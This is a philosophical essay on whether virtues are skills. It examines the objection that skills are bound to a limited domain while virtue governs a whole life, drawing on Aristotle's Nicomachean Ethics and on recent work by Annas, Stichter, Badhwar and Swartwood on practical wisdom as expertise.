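# Skills Bound to a Domain and Virtue That Governs a Whole Life

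## What skills, virtues and domains are, and the objection from scope

Philosophers since antiquity have compared good character with practical skill. The strongest version of the comparison holds that honesty, courage and kindness are skills, which people acquire much as they acquire carpentry or a second language. Plato and the Stoics, a later Greek school, held this view. Aristotle rejected it, and Julia Annas (2003), in *The Structure of Virtue*, describes him as alone among the ancients in doing so. Philosophers who have defended the view in recent decades face an old objection, that a skill belongs to a particular line of activity while a virtue should show itself in every part of a person's life.

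A nurse is patient and truthful on her ward. She tells patients what their scans show, stays to answer questions, and reports her own medication errors. At home she is evasive. She has not told her husband about a debt she has run up, and she changes the subject when her daughter asks why Grandpa has stopped driving. Does she have the virtue of honesty? Some people will say she plainly does not, because an honest person is honest with her husband. Others will say she has the virtue at work, whatever she does at home. It is also possible that she has only a professional competence in handling hard news, which is valuable but not a virtue. Choosing between these answers requires definitions of skill, virtue and domain.

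### Skill, domain, expertise

A skill is a learned capacity to do some range of tasks well, flexibly and reliably. A nurse skilled at drawing blood, for example, has learned to do it, can manage with all sorts of veins, and seldom misses. Tying shoelaces is also learned, but it is done in much the same way each time, and Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, sets it aside as too simple to help explain virtue. He adapts a contrast from Gilbert Ryle, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, between dispositions that are exercised in nearly the same way every time and dispositions that can be exercised in endlessly different ways. Telling the truth well takes a different form with a dying patient than with a tax inspector, so only skills with that kind of variety are good comparisons for virtue.

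Annas distinguishes a skill from a mere knack by requiring that an expert understand the subject as a whole and be able to explain and justify what she does. Patricia Benner studied nurses with a record of life-saving decisions in emergencies and found, as Stichter reports, that they often could not fully say how they had known what to do. Because of this, hospitals gave their judgment less weight than the doctors'. If Annas's test were applied strictly, these nurses would not count as experts, which is hard to accept given their results.

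A domain is the range of tasks, goals and standards within which a skill counts as a skill. The domain of chess includes the legal positions, the goal of winning, and the standards that make one move better than another. Someone who arranges chess pieces on the board into a pleasing pattern is acting outside that domain. A domain is therefore different from a place. When the nurse bandages her daughter's knee at the kitchen table, she exercises a nursing skill as well as she would on the ward, although she is not truthful at home as she is at work.

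Expertise is the highest level of a skill, and people reach it through long practice with feedback. Stichter cites the common estimate of ten years or 10,000 hours, but adds that learners must spend that time attempting what they cannot yet do, finding their mistakes and correcting them. Most drivers never do this, so they are still only good enough for a licence after forty years, while a few become experts. Stichter accepts that if full virtue is like expertise, few people have it, though many may be competent.

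### Virtue, practical wisdom, and traits

A virtue is a lasting, acquired excellence of character. Stichter quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's definition, which has two parts, a characteristic motivation towards some end and reliable success in achieving it. The honest person wants others not to be misled and regularly manages not to mislead them. Someone who blurts out truths because he enjoys the effect lacks the motivation. Someone who means well but believes whatever is convenient, and passes it on, does not reliably succeed.

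Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is excellence in judging what to do with a view to living well as a whole. The nurse would need it to decide well if the hospital offered her extra night shifts while her daughter was failing at school. She needs the money and the ward is short of staff, but the girl needs someone at home in the evenings. Badhwar (2013), in *Moral Character*, explains that Aristotle thought such wisdom must be global because it concerns a person's overall good, which no single sphere of life contains. Aristotle also held that practical wisdom brings the virtues of character with it, so he concluded that the virtues are global too. A strict Aristotelian would therefore take the nurse's evasions at home as evidence that she lacks full honesty on the ward as well.

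Psychologists and philosophers who study conduct distinguish global traits from local ones. A global trait is a disposition, such as honesty, that appears in every kind of situation that calls for it. A local trait appears in only one kind of situation, such as honesty in examinations or, in the philosopher John Doris's example, bravery when sailing with friends in rough weather. Two properties separate them: stability, which is behaving the same way when the same kind of situation recurs, and cross-situational consistency, which is showing the same trait in different kinds of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates both with temperance. A temperate woman shows stability if she eats moderately at restaurants this month and next, and consistency if she is also moderate when drinking, eating alone and eating at airports.

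The nurse has stability but lacks consistency. She was truthful with patients last spring and will be truthful with them next week, and her evasiveness at home is probably just as stable. Doris and Gilbert Harman, who drew on experiments in social psychology to argue that most people lack global virtues, accepted that local traits are common.

Rachana Kamtekar, a defender of the Aristotelian picture, argues, however, that consistency depends on the person's own outlook, values and plans, so conduct that looks erratic from outside may make sense to the person herself. The nurse may think that a patient has a right to the facts and that a family has a claim to be spared worry. This argument has some weight, but it should not excuse everything, since almost anyone can describe hiding a debt as sparing someone worry.

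### The objection

One reason to think that a virtue is a skill is that people acquire both by practice. They become builders by building, and honest by telling the truth even when it is to their disadvantage. Another reason is that both require judgment, because no set of rules covers every wall a builder will have to repair or every question a frightened patient will ask.

How much the likeness proves is a separate matter. Stichter sorts the views by strength. Some philosophers, Zagzebski among them, say only that virtues have skills associated with them, which supply the know-how. Aristotle held that virtue and skill share a structure, so that a study of one helps with the other. Stichter himself defends the strong claim that virtues are a type of skill, and this is the claim that the objection from scope attacks. It runs:

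1. Every skill has a limited domain.
2. Virtue has no limited domain, because it guides the whole of a person's life.
3. Therefore virtue is not a skill.

The objection from scope avoids a flaw in a similar argument by James Wallace, who claimed that virtues cannot be skills because all virtues are valuable and not all skills are. Zagzebski replied that every virtue could still be a skill, even if some skills are not virtues. Her reply does not work against the objection from scope, because its first premise covers every skill. If both premises are true, and "limited domain" means the same in each, the conclusion follows.

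Stichter has a general rule for supposed differences between virtues and skills. Each kind of skill has its own peculiarities, and a peculiarity of virtue does not count against virtue being a skill as long as it comes from virtue's connection with morality. He would treat breadth this way. But a defender who relies on this rule has to deny the first premise, and needs a reason other than the wish to keep virtue among the skills. If having limits is part of what makes something a skill, exempting moral skills assumes the point in dispute.

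The objection from scope is also distinct from other objections to comparing virtue with skill. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, lists seven standard ones. The closest to it is that virtue requires practical wisdom and skill does not. Another is that a skill is a mere capacity, which may go unused, while a virtue is a disposition to act. A tennis player who makes a half-hearted effort is no less skilled for it, whereas a half-hearted attempt at kindness counts against a person's kindness. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, answers that the contrast disappears when we evaluate the performer rather than the performance, since a surgeon who does not care about her patients is a bad doctor however good her technique. Dougherty objects that a retired surgeon may keep the skill without any such commitment, and nobody can fault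 her for it.

There are two possible explanations for why the nurse speaks plainly to patients but not to her husband. She may be able to speak plainly to him but prefer not to, in which case the problem is motivation and has little to do with the limits of skills. Or she may have learned to give bad news only at work, with a chart in her hand and a colleague nearby, and not know how to begin at home, in which case the problem is the scope of her skill.

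### What "scope" can mean

The premises are weaker than they look because "scope" has at least three meanings, and a skill can be narrow in one sense and wide in another.

Often the word refers to the range of situations covered. In Plato's *Laches*, Laches, who has a reputation for knowing about courage, points to men fighting in battle but cannot say what they have in common with people who bear illness or poverty bravely, though courage covers them all. Badhwar's *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* illustrates what global virtue demands with an imaginary man called Generoso. If he is generous with his time towards his students, he must also be generous, where appropriate, towards his parents, siblings, children and coworkers. But many skills also cover a wide range of situations. A woman who speaks Portuguese well speaks it at work, at funerals and when she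 has a fever. So the first premise is doubtful on this reading, and the second is doubtful too if real people's virtues reach only into parts of their lives.

Scope may instead mean the range of ends that a person weighs. In chess the end is winning, and Stichter observes that even a committed expert at a skill need not reflect on how practicing it fits into a well-lived life. Nursing has more ends than chess, and they can conflict, as when a nurse must weigh a patient's comfort against alertness or one patient's needs against another's. But the standards of nursing do not settle how many night shifts a nurse should work for the sake of her daughter's schooling. Questions like that call for practical wisdom, which is not limited to a fixed list of considerations.

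Virtue also has authority over other activities. A sensible person decides when to practise medicine, when to play tennis and when to give up either, and skill in medicine or tennis doesn't settle those questions. On Dougherty's account of roles, the demands of a practice apply to people who hold a position in it, so a doctor ought to see patients and a retired doctor need not. But nobody retires from living before death, and Annas treats this as one of the marks that distinguish virtue from car repair. Breadth alone doesn't give a skill this authority. Fluent Portuguese can be used in any activity, but it doesn't determine which activities to pursue.

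Anyone who makes the objection has to keep to one of these meanings throughout. The objection is much stronger as a claim about ends or authority than as a claim about situations. But it then applies more to practical wisdom than to honesty or patience individually, since being honest does not settle how the nurse should divide her week. Stichter concedes the point about wisdom. He doubts that broad knowledge of what is good and bad for people fits the model of a skill, but he maintains that the virtues of character are skills, and that they need wisdom because they are moral skills. His position works only if the need for wisdom can be something added to the skill of honesty. Aristotle would have disagreed, because he thought no one could be fully honest without wisdom.

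### Two replies

Annas denies the first premise. She argues that living is itself a domain, and that virtue is what the Stoics called the skill of living, a global expertise alongside the local ones. A person exercises it by making something unified out of what she already has when she starts to reflect, such as a family, a job, an upbringing and some half-examined values. Annas admits that, unlike with local skills, nobody fixes the end in advance and nobody can stop having it. In a passage from her later book *Intelligent Virtue*, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, she describes the virtues as making up a person's character in various areas of life, and happiness as the way that person lives her life overall. On this reply, the nurse resembles a language student who has learned the future tense and some vocabulary but cannot yet hold a conversation.

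The reply must show that living has standards of better and worse performance, and that people can practise it and learn from their errors. The nurse finds out within a minute whether she has explained a diagnosis badly, but she may take twenty years to find out that she has arranged her life badly, or never find out, and she cannot live it again. Daniel Jacobson, whom Stichter cites, raises the related worry that the skill model gained its plausibility from separate virtues such as courage and kindness, where feedback comes sooner. The defender must also explain what "domain" means if nothing lies outside it, since chess and nursing get their standards partly from what they leave out.

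The other reply denies the second premise by saying that virtues are local too. Badhwar holds that a courageous judge can be an unkind mother and still have a judge's virtues, because virtue and practical wisdom extend over broad areas of a life without covering all of it. On that view the nurse may well be honest as a nurse. A defender of this reply would have to show that her conduct on the ward is an excellence of hers, and that it would survive without the charts, audits and colleagues that make lying there difficult. The defender would also have to say how narrow a virtue can be. Badhwar thinks very narrow virtues are impossible, because a virtue requires understanding and understanding requires some generality, so bravery confined to sailing with friends would not qualify. She allows that a woman who is kind in most of the important settings of her life, and surprisingly unkind in a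 few, is still pretty kind. It is harder to say the same of the nurse's honesty, because she fails at it with her family.

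## Aristotle on crafts with partial ends and wisdom about a whole life

The objection from scope goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a fourth-century BC work on how to live well. Aristotle compares practical wisdom with craft (Greek *techne*), a reasoned ability to make or bring about a particular kind of thing, such as a house or a patient's recovery. He finds two differences. First, a person who makes something has a goal outside the making, while a person who acts well has no further goal. Second, a craft has a partial end, such as health, while practical wisdom concerns living well as a whole. Readers often confuse these differences, but the objection from scope rests on the second, so a philosopher can answer the first without answering the objection.

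Scholars cite the work by the page, column and line of the standard Greek edition, so 1094a9 means page 1094, left column, line 9.

### One craft under another

Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by remarking that every craft seems to aim at some good (1094a1–3). Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, military strategy at victory, and household management at wealth. Some crafts also serve others. People make bridles so that others can ride, and cavalrymen ride so that the general can win. The goal of the higher craft is preferable, because people pursue the lower goal for the sake of the higher (1094a9–16). So a rider can tell a bridle-maker that a bridle is bad, even if it is handsome and the leatherwork is excellent.

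The ordering has to stop somewhere, or people would want everything for the sake of something else and their desire would be empty. If there is an end we want for itself, and everything else for its sake, Aristotle thinks knowing it would help us to live, as a target helps an archer (1094a18–24). He assigns this knowledge to politics. Statesmen decide which branches of knowledge a city should have, who should learn them and up to what point, and the goal of politics includes the goals of the rest (1094a26–b7). A general knows how to win, but his knowledge of strategy doesn't settle how much of the city's money a victory is worth. Aristotle holds that political wisdom and practical wisdom are the same state of mind, as Jagannathan (2017) points out in *The Labors of Wisdom*, so Aristotle's remarks about the statesman bear on anyone trying to run a life.

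The argument does not prove that there is a single highest end. Every pursuit could have a final end without all of them sharing the same one, just as every road leads somewhere but not all roads lead to the same town. Aristotle allows for this a few chapters later, when he says that if there are several final ends, the one we are looking for is the most final (1097a28–30).

Aristotle has a second argument that a whole person has an end. A carpenter and a shoemaker have functions, and so do an eye, a hand and a foot, so he asks whether a human being could have none (1097b28–33). He rules out mere living, which we share with plants, and perceiving, which we share with horses. That leaves activity involving reason. A good lyre-player does well what lyre-players do, and likewise the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and with the best and most complete virtue if there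 are many (1098a7–18). He adds "in a complete life", since one swallow does not make a spring. Alasdair MacIntyre, a twentieth-century philosopher, later built on the idea that a life has to be judged as a whole.

Aristotle's comparison of human beings with shoemakers shows how he sees the two standards. A shoemaker has to meet the standard for shoemakers only when he is making shoes. He has to meet the standard for human beings both at work and at home, such as when he is with his father, who is losing his memory. The comparison is weak as a proof that human beings have a function. Shoemakers have one because other people want shoes, but human beings do not exist to meet a similar demand.

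### Making and acting

The other difference, between making and acting, emerges from a puzzle. People become just by doing just actions, but to do just actions they would seem to need to be just already. Aristotle answers in Book 2, chapter 4, that someone can write a grammatical sentence without knowing grammar, either by luck or because another person dictated it (1105a21–26). He then says that virtue is only partly like craft. A table is good if it is well made, even if the carpenter hated making it, but acting justly also depends on the state of the person who acts. She must know what she is doing, choose the action for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character (1105a26–b5). Someone who returns a wallet because he has noticed the security camera is not acting justly, even though a just person would also return it.

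None of these three conditions concerns how much of a person's life a virtue must cover. The nurse who is truthful on her ward and evasive at home could meet all of them at work. She knows what the scans show, she tells patients because they ought to know, and she has done so for years. A firm character must be stable, but Aristotle does not say in this chapter whether it also requires her to be truthful with her husband.

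In Book 6, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that making and acting are different things, neither a kind of the other, and defines craft as a disposition to make things with true reasoning (1140a1–10). In the next chapter he infers that practical wisdom is not a craft, since a builder's goal is the house, whereas acting well is its own goal (1140b1–7). He adds that in a craft, someone who goes wrong on purpose is preferable to someone who can't help it, while with practical wisdom the reverse is true (1140b22–24). For example, a teacher who misspells a word to check that her pupils are paying attention is still a good speller, but someone who cheats his sister on purpose is worse than someone who miscounts her share. Echeñique (2018) draws a related contrast from Aristotle, that doctors can use their knowledge to cure or to kill, while a person with a virtue is disposed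 to act well. He gives even more weight to the point that the end of a craft is a product beyond the craft itself.

A skill theorist has a good answer to the point about products, which is that many skills have none. A dancer who dances well has done what she set out to do, and the lyre-player in Aristotle's own example leaves nothing behind when he stops. Aristotle could reply that dancing is then not a craft in his sense, but the skill theorist can accept this, because virtue would still be a skill if it resembled dancing rather than carpentry. She still has to deal with the deliberate mistake. She also has to deal with the demand that a just person choose the act for its own sake, since a dancer can dance beautifully for the money.

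But even if she deals with those as well, the difference in ends remains. The evidence is in the opening chapter of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle says that crafts are ordered in the same way whether their goals are activities or products (1094a16–18). Riding is an activity and a bridle is a product, and both come under strategy. In the same way, a lyre-player's end is to play well, and nothing she knows about playing well settles whether she should practise on the evening her brother comes home from hospital.

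Someone can also aim at the whole of life and still be making something. A lawgiver would do this if he treated citizens' lives as things to be made well through drill and regulation, the way a shipbuilder makes a ship.

Aristotle's definition of the practically wise person concerns the difference in ends. She deliberates well about what is good for herself with a view to living well in general, rather than in a particular respect such as health or strength (1140a25–28). As evidence, Aristotle notes that we call someone wise in a particular respect when he reasons well towards a good goal that belongs to no craft (1140a28–30). Someone may be wise about money or friends, for example. So a person's practical thinking can be limited to a partial end even when he isn't making anything, which is another reason to keep the difference between partial and general ends separate from the difference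 between making and acting.

### A doctor and her son

Suppose a doctor is treating a man with a dangerous blood infection when her neighbour rings to say that her six-year-old son has a fever and is crying for her. She knows which antibiotic the man needs and how often someone must check his blood pressure tonight. She also knows that her son probably has a virus and will probably be better by Thursday, and that the colleague whose shift starts at six is competent.

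She can stay, or she can brief her colleague and drive home. If she does either properly, the patient will get good treatment, and another doctor who read the notes would find nothing wrong. So the standards of medicine give her no reason to prefer one choice over the other, though they rule out leaving without briefing anyone.

A doctor has to decide whether to stay with a patient tonight or go home to her son, who is ill but less sick than the patient. The rule of treating the sickest first does not settle the question, because doctors use it to put waiting patients in order. If she ran her life by it, she would never go home, since a hospital always has somebody sicker than her son. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal (3.3, 1112b11–15). That is true of her while she is thinking as a doctor, but tonight she has to decide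 whether to go on thinking as one.

She might also consider that she was away the last time the boy was ill, that the man is frightened and has no family in the city, and that her colleague has never met him. Weighing all of this is not part of any craft. The hospital may have a rule that the doctor on call must stay, and in most cases that would settle the question. But whoever wrote the rule had to decide how much family life doctors should give up for it, and medical knowledge would not have answered that either. This is the question of how far a city should pursue each kind of knowledge, which Aristotle assigns to the statesman.

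A wise person regulates a craft without taking it over. Aristotle says that practical wisdom gives orders for the sake of philosophical wisdom, the theoretical understanding he ranks higher, but does not give orders to it. To think otherwise would be like saying that political wisdom rules the gods because it gives orders about all the affairs of the state (1145a6–11). Similarly, the doctor's judgment about where she should be tonight does not affect the dose.

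The example is good evidence that medicine has a partial end, but much weaker evidence that a single body of knowledge determines the right answer, because two sensible doctors might choose differently without either being mistaken.

### How complete the end has to be

Scholars disagree about how much the wise person must know about the good life to choose well. Sarah Broadie coined the term "the Grand End View" for the position that the wise person has a full picture of the good life and uses it to work out what she should do today. Richard Kraut defends a version of this view, and C. D. C. Reeve and Terence Irwin read Aristotle similarly. According to Jagannathan, Reeve and Irwin hold that the wise person grasps first principles of action and can explain from them why she acts as she does, much as a craftsman can explain his work.

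Broadie rejects the view, objecting among other things that it is too philosophical to be useful and that a wise person would have to be a philosopher or study with one. Jagannathan groups her with readers who think that practical wisdom is knowledge of what is good in the concrete situation, because human affairs vary too much for useful generalisations. On this reading, the doctor needs to see that the man is frightened and that her colleague will be kind to him, but she doesn't need a theory of how work and family fit together.

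The texts give some support to both sides. The archer's target favours the grand end, as does a passage where Aristotle says that good deliberation in the unqualified sense succeeds with reference to the goal of life, and describes practical wisdom as a true apprehension of the goal (1142b28–33). But he also says that virtue makes us aim at the right target while wisdom makes us do what leads to it (1144a7–9), which sounds as if character supplies the end and wisdom only the means. A little later he says that practical reasoning starts from a premise describing the best thing, at which the action aims, but he adds that any description will do for the purposes of the argument (1144a31–33), so he requires a starting point without specifying its content.

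Jessica Moss takes seriously the division of labour between character and wisdom. She accepts that the wise person grasps the end as an end, the starting point for deliberation, but denies that wisdom gives the end its content. She also suggests that Aristotle may have meant his general account of the good for people who teach and rule others, while everyone else gains the wisdom they need from ordinary experience. Jagannathan replies that Aristotle never divides his audience in this way. At the end of the *Ethics* he tells his listeners to study laws so that they can bring up their own children well and perhaps improve their cities.

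John McDowell, another philosopher on Broadie's side of the debate, is harder to place. He rejects deductivism, the idea that a wise person deduces what to do from a general account of the good. But he does think that the wise person grasps something universal and chooses wisely by applying it. Her grasp consists in seeing what to do in one situation after another, so she could not write it down beforehand. McDowell therefore keeps an end that covers the whole of life but rejects the idea that the wise person has a blueprint for it.

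Jagannathan tries to take a position between the camps. On his account, the wise person knows what makes each virtue worth having, for example that temperance keeps a life in order and that wit is good for company, and she knows how the virtues fit together into one life. She draws on this knowledge when her experience isn't enough to guide her. In his example, a woman called Marta is looking for a way to be generous and decides to give a gift. Generosity is worth having for its own sake, but nobody could organise a life around it, so Marta also needs some idea of where giving belongs among the other things she cares about. Similarly, the doctor may have been devoted to her patients and her son for years out of habit alone. The first time she can't look after both, habit isn't enough, and it helps to have some idea of what each devotion is for.

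A reading like this fits the texts best. Aristotle needs the wise person to start from a conception of what is best, and it would be strange for him not to spell out that conception if he thought she needed it fully worked out. He also makes a complaint rather like Broadie's against Plato's single Form of the good. He can't see how a weaver or a carpenter would do better work for knowing "this 'good itself'", and he notes that a doctor studies the health of a particular man (1097a8–13). The complaint doesn't defeat his own account, because his highest good is meant to be achievable, but he can hardly have wanted an account that was equally useless.

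The objection from scope does not depend on who is right about the grand end. The doctor's end is complete because she cannot dismiss her son's fever as someone else's responsibility, and Broadie can agree with that. The dispute matters more to philosophers who want to treat wisdom as an expertise, because a grand end would give them something a learner could study and a teacher could explain.

### Courage in battle

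Aristotle gives courage a limited domain, whereas in Plato's *Laches* it covers every kind of fear. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book 3, chapter 6, he says that we call people brave about poverty or disease because of a resemblance, but that courage in the proper sense concerns death, the most terrible thing. The courageous man is chiefly the one who is fearless in the face of a noble death, and the noblest deaths occur in battle rather than at sea or from disease (1115a10–35).

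For Aristotle, single virtues have domains, so the premise that virtue has no limited domain is false of courage or temperance taken alone. But the domain of courage differs from that of a craft. Aristotle defines it by a kind of situation, and the courageous person's end is not confined to that situation. He stands his ground for the sake of what is noble, which Aristotle calls the end of virtue (1115b11–13), and the temperate person at dinner has the same end. A bridle-maker's end is a bridle, and he shares that end with other bridle-makers.

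Aristotle says that the courageous man is fearless at sea too, but not in the way that experienced sailors are. Their experience makes them hopeful in a storm, whereas he has given up hope of safety and dislikes the thought of dying this way (1115a35–b4). The sailors' calm comes from a skill bound to one domain and would be of little use to them on a battlefield.

To stand firm for the sake of the noble, a soldier needs practical wisdom, because he cannot judge whether a stand is noble from knowledge of battles alone. He might be holding a bridge so that a village can escape, or so that his friends can finish looting it. Aristotle distinguishes natural virtue, which children and animals can have, from virtue in the strict sense. A naturally brave person without understanding is like a strong body without sight, which may stumble badly (1144b1–14).

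From this Aristotle argues that nobody can have one virtue in the strict sense without having the others. Being good in the strict sense requires practical wisdom, which in turn requires virtue of character, because wickedness deceives people about the ends from which they start to deliberate (1144a34–36). He concedes that a person may be naturally suited to one virtue and not to another, but anyone who has practical wisdom will have all the virtues that make someone good without qualification (1144b30–1145a2).

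The last step depends on wisdom's end being complete. A manager who is generous but dreads being disliked might give the whole bonus fund to the employee who complains loudest, because her fear has distorted her generosity. If wisdom came in separate parts, as the crafts do, a person could have the part that goes with giving but lack the part that goes with fear, and so have one strict virtue without the other. Aristotle can rule this out only because the wise person deliberates about her life as a whole, so that a fault anywhere in her character will distort some of her judgments. Jagannathan makes the same connection when he says that a generous person cannot coherently aim at generosity alone.

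Aristotle remarks that some men who are cowards in war are nevertheless generous and face the loss of money with confidence (1115a20–22). By his argument in Book 6, these men cannot be generous in the strict sense, so what they have must be natural virtue or a good habit. He would have to say the same of Badhwar's courageous judge who is an unkind mother. Anyone who calls the judge courageous without qualification has to give up either the claim that strict virtue needs practical wisdom or the claim that practical wisdom is undivided.

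## Whether wisdom about living can be an expertise

Aristotle held that practical wisdom is undivided and that it is not a craft. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, because people might learn to judge a whole life the way fire commanders learn to judge a burning building, through years of hard cases. Jason Swartwood's *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013) argues that they do. If he is right, the objection from scope fails even for practical wisdom, where it looked strongest, since the virtue of weighing all of a person's ends would itself be a skill.

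### Swartwood's argument

Swartwood takes practical wisdom to be the understanding that lets a person make reliably good decisions about how to live, all things considered, rather than about how to get rich or fit. He is mainly interested in the degree of wisdom that some real people could reach, not the perfect wisdom of someone who always acts as well as possible.

Swartwood thinks these decisions are hard in two ways, which he calls complex choice and challenging performance. Suppose a man has to tell a touchy colleague that her report is full of mistakes. The choice is complex because he must weigh honesty, her feelings, the client who will read the report and his own position, probably in little time. The performance is challenging because he must then tell her, and stay calm when she gets angry.

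On his account, a person understands how to conduct herself in a field if she can identify reasons for action accurately, and not by luck, across a wide range of situations. Some of these reasons concern success in the field. A dog trainer sees that a shy dog avoids people's eyes, so she gives it a treat when it looks at her. Other reasons concern obstacles in the person herself. The trainer notices that she is tired and a little afraid of a snappish dog, so she takes a break. Chess players seldom need reasons of this second kind, because a good move is easy to make once they have found it.

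Swartwood agrees with McDowell that a perfectly virtuous person would not need skills of self-control, because she wouldn't be tempted to tell a racist joke at a party. But most decent people sometimes have to stop themselves from saying something they shouldn't, so wisdom in real people will include knowing how to do that.

The empirical half of the argument comes from research on how experts decide under pressure. Swartwood relies on the recognition-primed decision model, which researchers developed by studying firefighters and have since tested in chess, military tactics and even grain inspection. An experienced commander doesn't usually compare options. She recognises a pattern she has dealt with before, and a course of action comes to mind with it. If she has time, she checks the idea, and if the fire is unlike any she has seen, she reasons it out. Swartwood adds research on musicians,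 writers and athletes, and arrives at five abilities:

- intuitive ability, which is seeing what to do quickly and without deliberation;
- deliberative ability, which is working out or testing a decision by conscious effort when intuition is missing or inadequate;
- metacognitive ability, which is judging when to rely on intuition and when to stop and think;
- self-regulative ability, which is knowing how to manage one's surroundings, feelings and motives so as to carry out the decision;
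- self-cultivation ability, which is knowing how to arrange one's practice and experience so that the other abilities improve over the years.

The argument then runs:

1. In any field of complex choice and challenging performance, people who understand how to conduct themselves will very probably do so by means of these five abilities.
2. Wisdom is understanding how to conduct oneself in such a field, the field of all-things-considered decisions.
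3. So wisdom in real people will very probably consist of the five abilities.
4. Expert decision-making skill just is the five abilities.
5. So wisdom is an expert decision-making skill.

Swartwood gives two reasons for the first step. The abilities turn up in all the fields of this kind that psychologists have studied, and human limits explain why they would. People can't reason through everything, so they need quick judgment. Quick judgment is sometimes wrong, so they also need deliberation to correct it, and then some way of telling which to use.

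Swartwood also thinks the five abilities settle a dispute between Annas, who requires experts to be able to explain their decisions, and Stichter, who replies that many experts cannot. The nurses who saved lives but could not say how they knew what to do had plenty of intuitive ability. But an expert also needs to reason when a case matches nothing in her memory, and Swartwood expects that wise people who reflect on past choices will learn at least rough principles about what is kind or just.

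The first step of the argument describes the understanding an expert would have, but it doesn't establish that anyone can acquire that understanding in a given field. Swartwood himself notes that reliable intuition develops only where people get clear and accurate feedback on their decisions. Stockbrokers and people who forecast historical events don't get such feedback, and simple rules or algorithms usually do better than their unaided judgment. Yet choosing stocks is complex, and holding on to them in a crash is surely a challenging performance. If living is more like picking stocks than fighting fires, a wise person would still need the five abilities, but there might be no wise people.

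### Whether an expert judges ends

Stichter imagines an expert tennis player who stops to help the victims of a car accident, knowing that she will miss her match. She has judged well that people's lives matter more than tennis, but nobody would say that this made her a better tennis player. He argues that the end of a skill is fixed, and that a person can be superb at pursuing it without asking whether it is worth pursuing. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* (2016), Stichter gives the example of someone who works hard to become an expert in deceptive advertising. If she also became wise, she would leave the business. John Hacker-Wright and Kristján Kristjánsson have raised similar objections to modelling wisdom on skill.

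Swartwood anticipated part of this, arguing that firefighters have several ends, including their own safety, the safety of the public and the protection of property. A commander may have to choose between getting someone to safety and controlling the fire, and so has to work out what fighting this fire well means. He compares her to a woman who wants to be kind to her dying brother and has to decide whether kindness means telling him that his wife has been unfaithful. Stichter replies that the firefighter merely has several fixed goals instead of one, and that balancing them is different from asking whether they are worth pursuing.

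Cheng-hung Tsai, in *Wisdom* (2023), calls this the Deliberation Objection and replies that experts can and should deliberate about the final end of their field. Swartwood, in *Practice for Wisdom* (2023), uses teaching as an example against Stichter. A new teacher may assume that her job is to get pupils through the examination. An expert teacher will have asked whether that is the aim, or whether it is to give them certain skills, good academic habits, or traits such as curiosity, and she may have rejected the view of teaching she was given. So if teaching is a skill, some skills involve setting ends.

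This is a good answer to the claim that experts never judge ends, but the tennis player is a different case. The teacher can decide what teaching is for without deciding whether to give up her Sundays to it while her marriage is in trouble. Swartwood grants a difference of this kind. He says an expert firefighter could use her understanding to set destructive fires, but nobody can use wisdom for the wrong ends, because a wise person considers the whole range of goals and a firefighter only some of them. This is close to Aristotle's point about partial ends.

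Swartwood denies that the concession does any damage. In the later paper he separates the claim that wisdom is a skill from the more modest claim that wisdom shares particular features with certain skills. To defend the modest claim, he imagines a zoologist who discovers a new breed of dog and wants to know whether rat poison will harm it. If its physiology is like that of other dogs in the relevant way, its unique coat does not matter. Similarly, having to judge ends makes a wise person's decisions harder, but gives us no reason to expect her to make them without intuition or deliberation.

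So the difference in ends remains, but it does little harm to the modest claim. Examples cannot easily settle whether it defeats the stronger claim, that wisdom is a skill. Every uncontroversial skill has a partial end, so we have no clear cases for testing whether a skill must have one. Stichter could insist that the only skilled part of teaching is pursuing ends the teacher already has. Swartwood considers this reply and suggests that it might rest on a suspicion that nobody can practise choosing ends and find out how well she has done.

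### Feedback and deliberate practice

Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expert performance, found that years of experience in a field are a poor guide to how good someone is, and that time spent in deliberate practice is a better one. Deliberate practice is practice under conditions that let a person improve particular parts of her performance. Joshua Shepherd quotes Ericsson's four conditions in *Practical structure and moral skill*. The learner has a task with a well-defined goal, wants to improve, gets feedback, and has plenty of opportunity to repeat the task and gradually refine her performance.

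A man whose employer offers him a better job in another city, just after his wife has settled into hers, may badly want to decide well. He then meets the condition about motivation but fails three others. His goal is to live well, or for the two of them to live well, and he could not say exactly what would count as achieving it. In five years he will know how things went in the city they chose, but not how they would have gone in the other. And he may face a choice like this two or three times in his life, with different people depending on him each time.

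He gets better feedback on smaller decisions. He often has to decide whether to tell a friend that an idea is bad, and he sees the friend's face when he does. Even then the feedback can mislead him, because people are often grateful for flattery. Daniel Jacobson made this sort of objection to the skill model in 2005. When a decision turns out badly, we regret it by our own standards, which may themselves be wrong. Other people's anger or admiration also trains us, but only to meet their expectations, and they may be wrong about what matters. Stichter adds that feedback can come late. Piloting a large ship in a harbour is harder to learn than driving a car, partly because the pilot takes longer to see the effects of his actions, and the effect of a decision on one's life as a whole can take far longer to appear.

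Swartwood reports two replies from Tsai. One is that experts exist even in what psychologists call low-validity environments, where the available cues do not reliably predict what will happen, so expertise may not strictly require good feedback. This would help more if we had an independent way of telling experts at living from people who merely sound wise. We can check a forecaster's predictions against what happened, even if the forecaster learns little from the check, but people who disagree about how to live often also disagree about what a good outcome would be. *Wisdom* acknowledges in a heading the complaint that feedback about wisdom is contentious.

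His other reply is that living well breaks down into a hierarchy of smaller goals, and that people can get adequate feedback on those. This is partly right, since a person can find out whether she is keeping her friends, paying her debts and looking after her health. But the man with the job offer might be a good husband and good at his work, and still not know how much of one to give up for the other. He needs wisdom to make that decision, and he can't learn how to make it from feedback on each goal separately.

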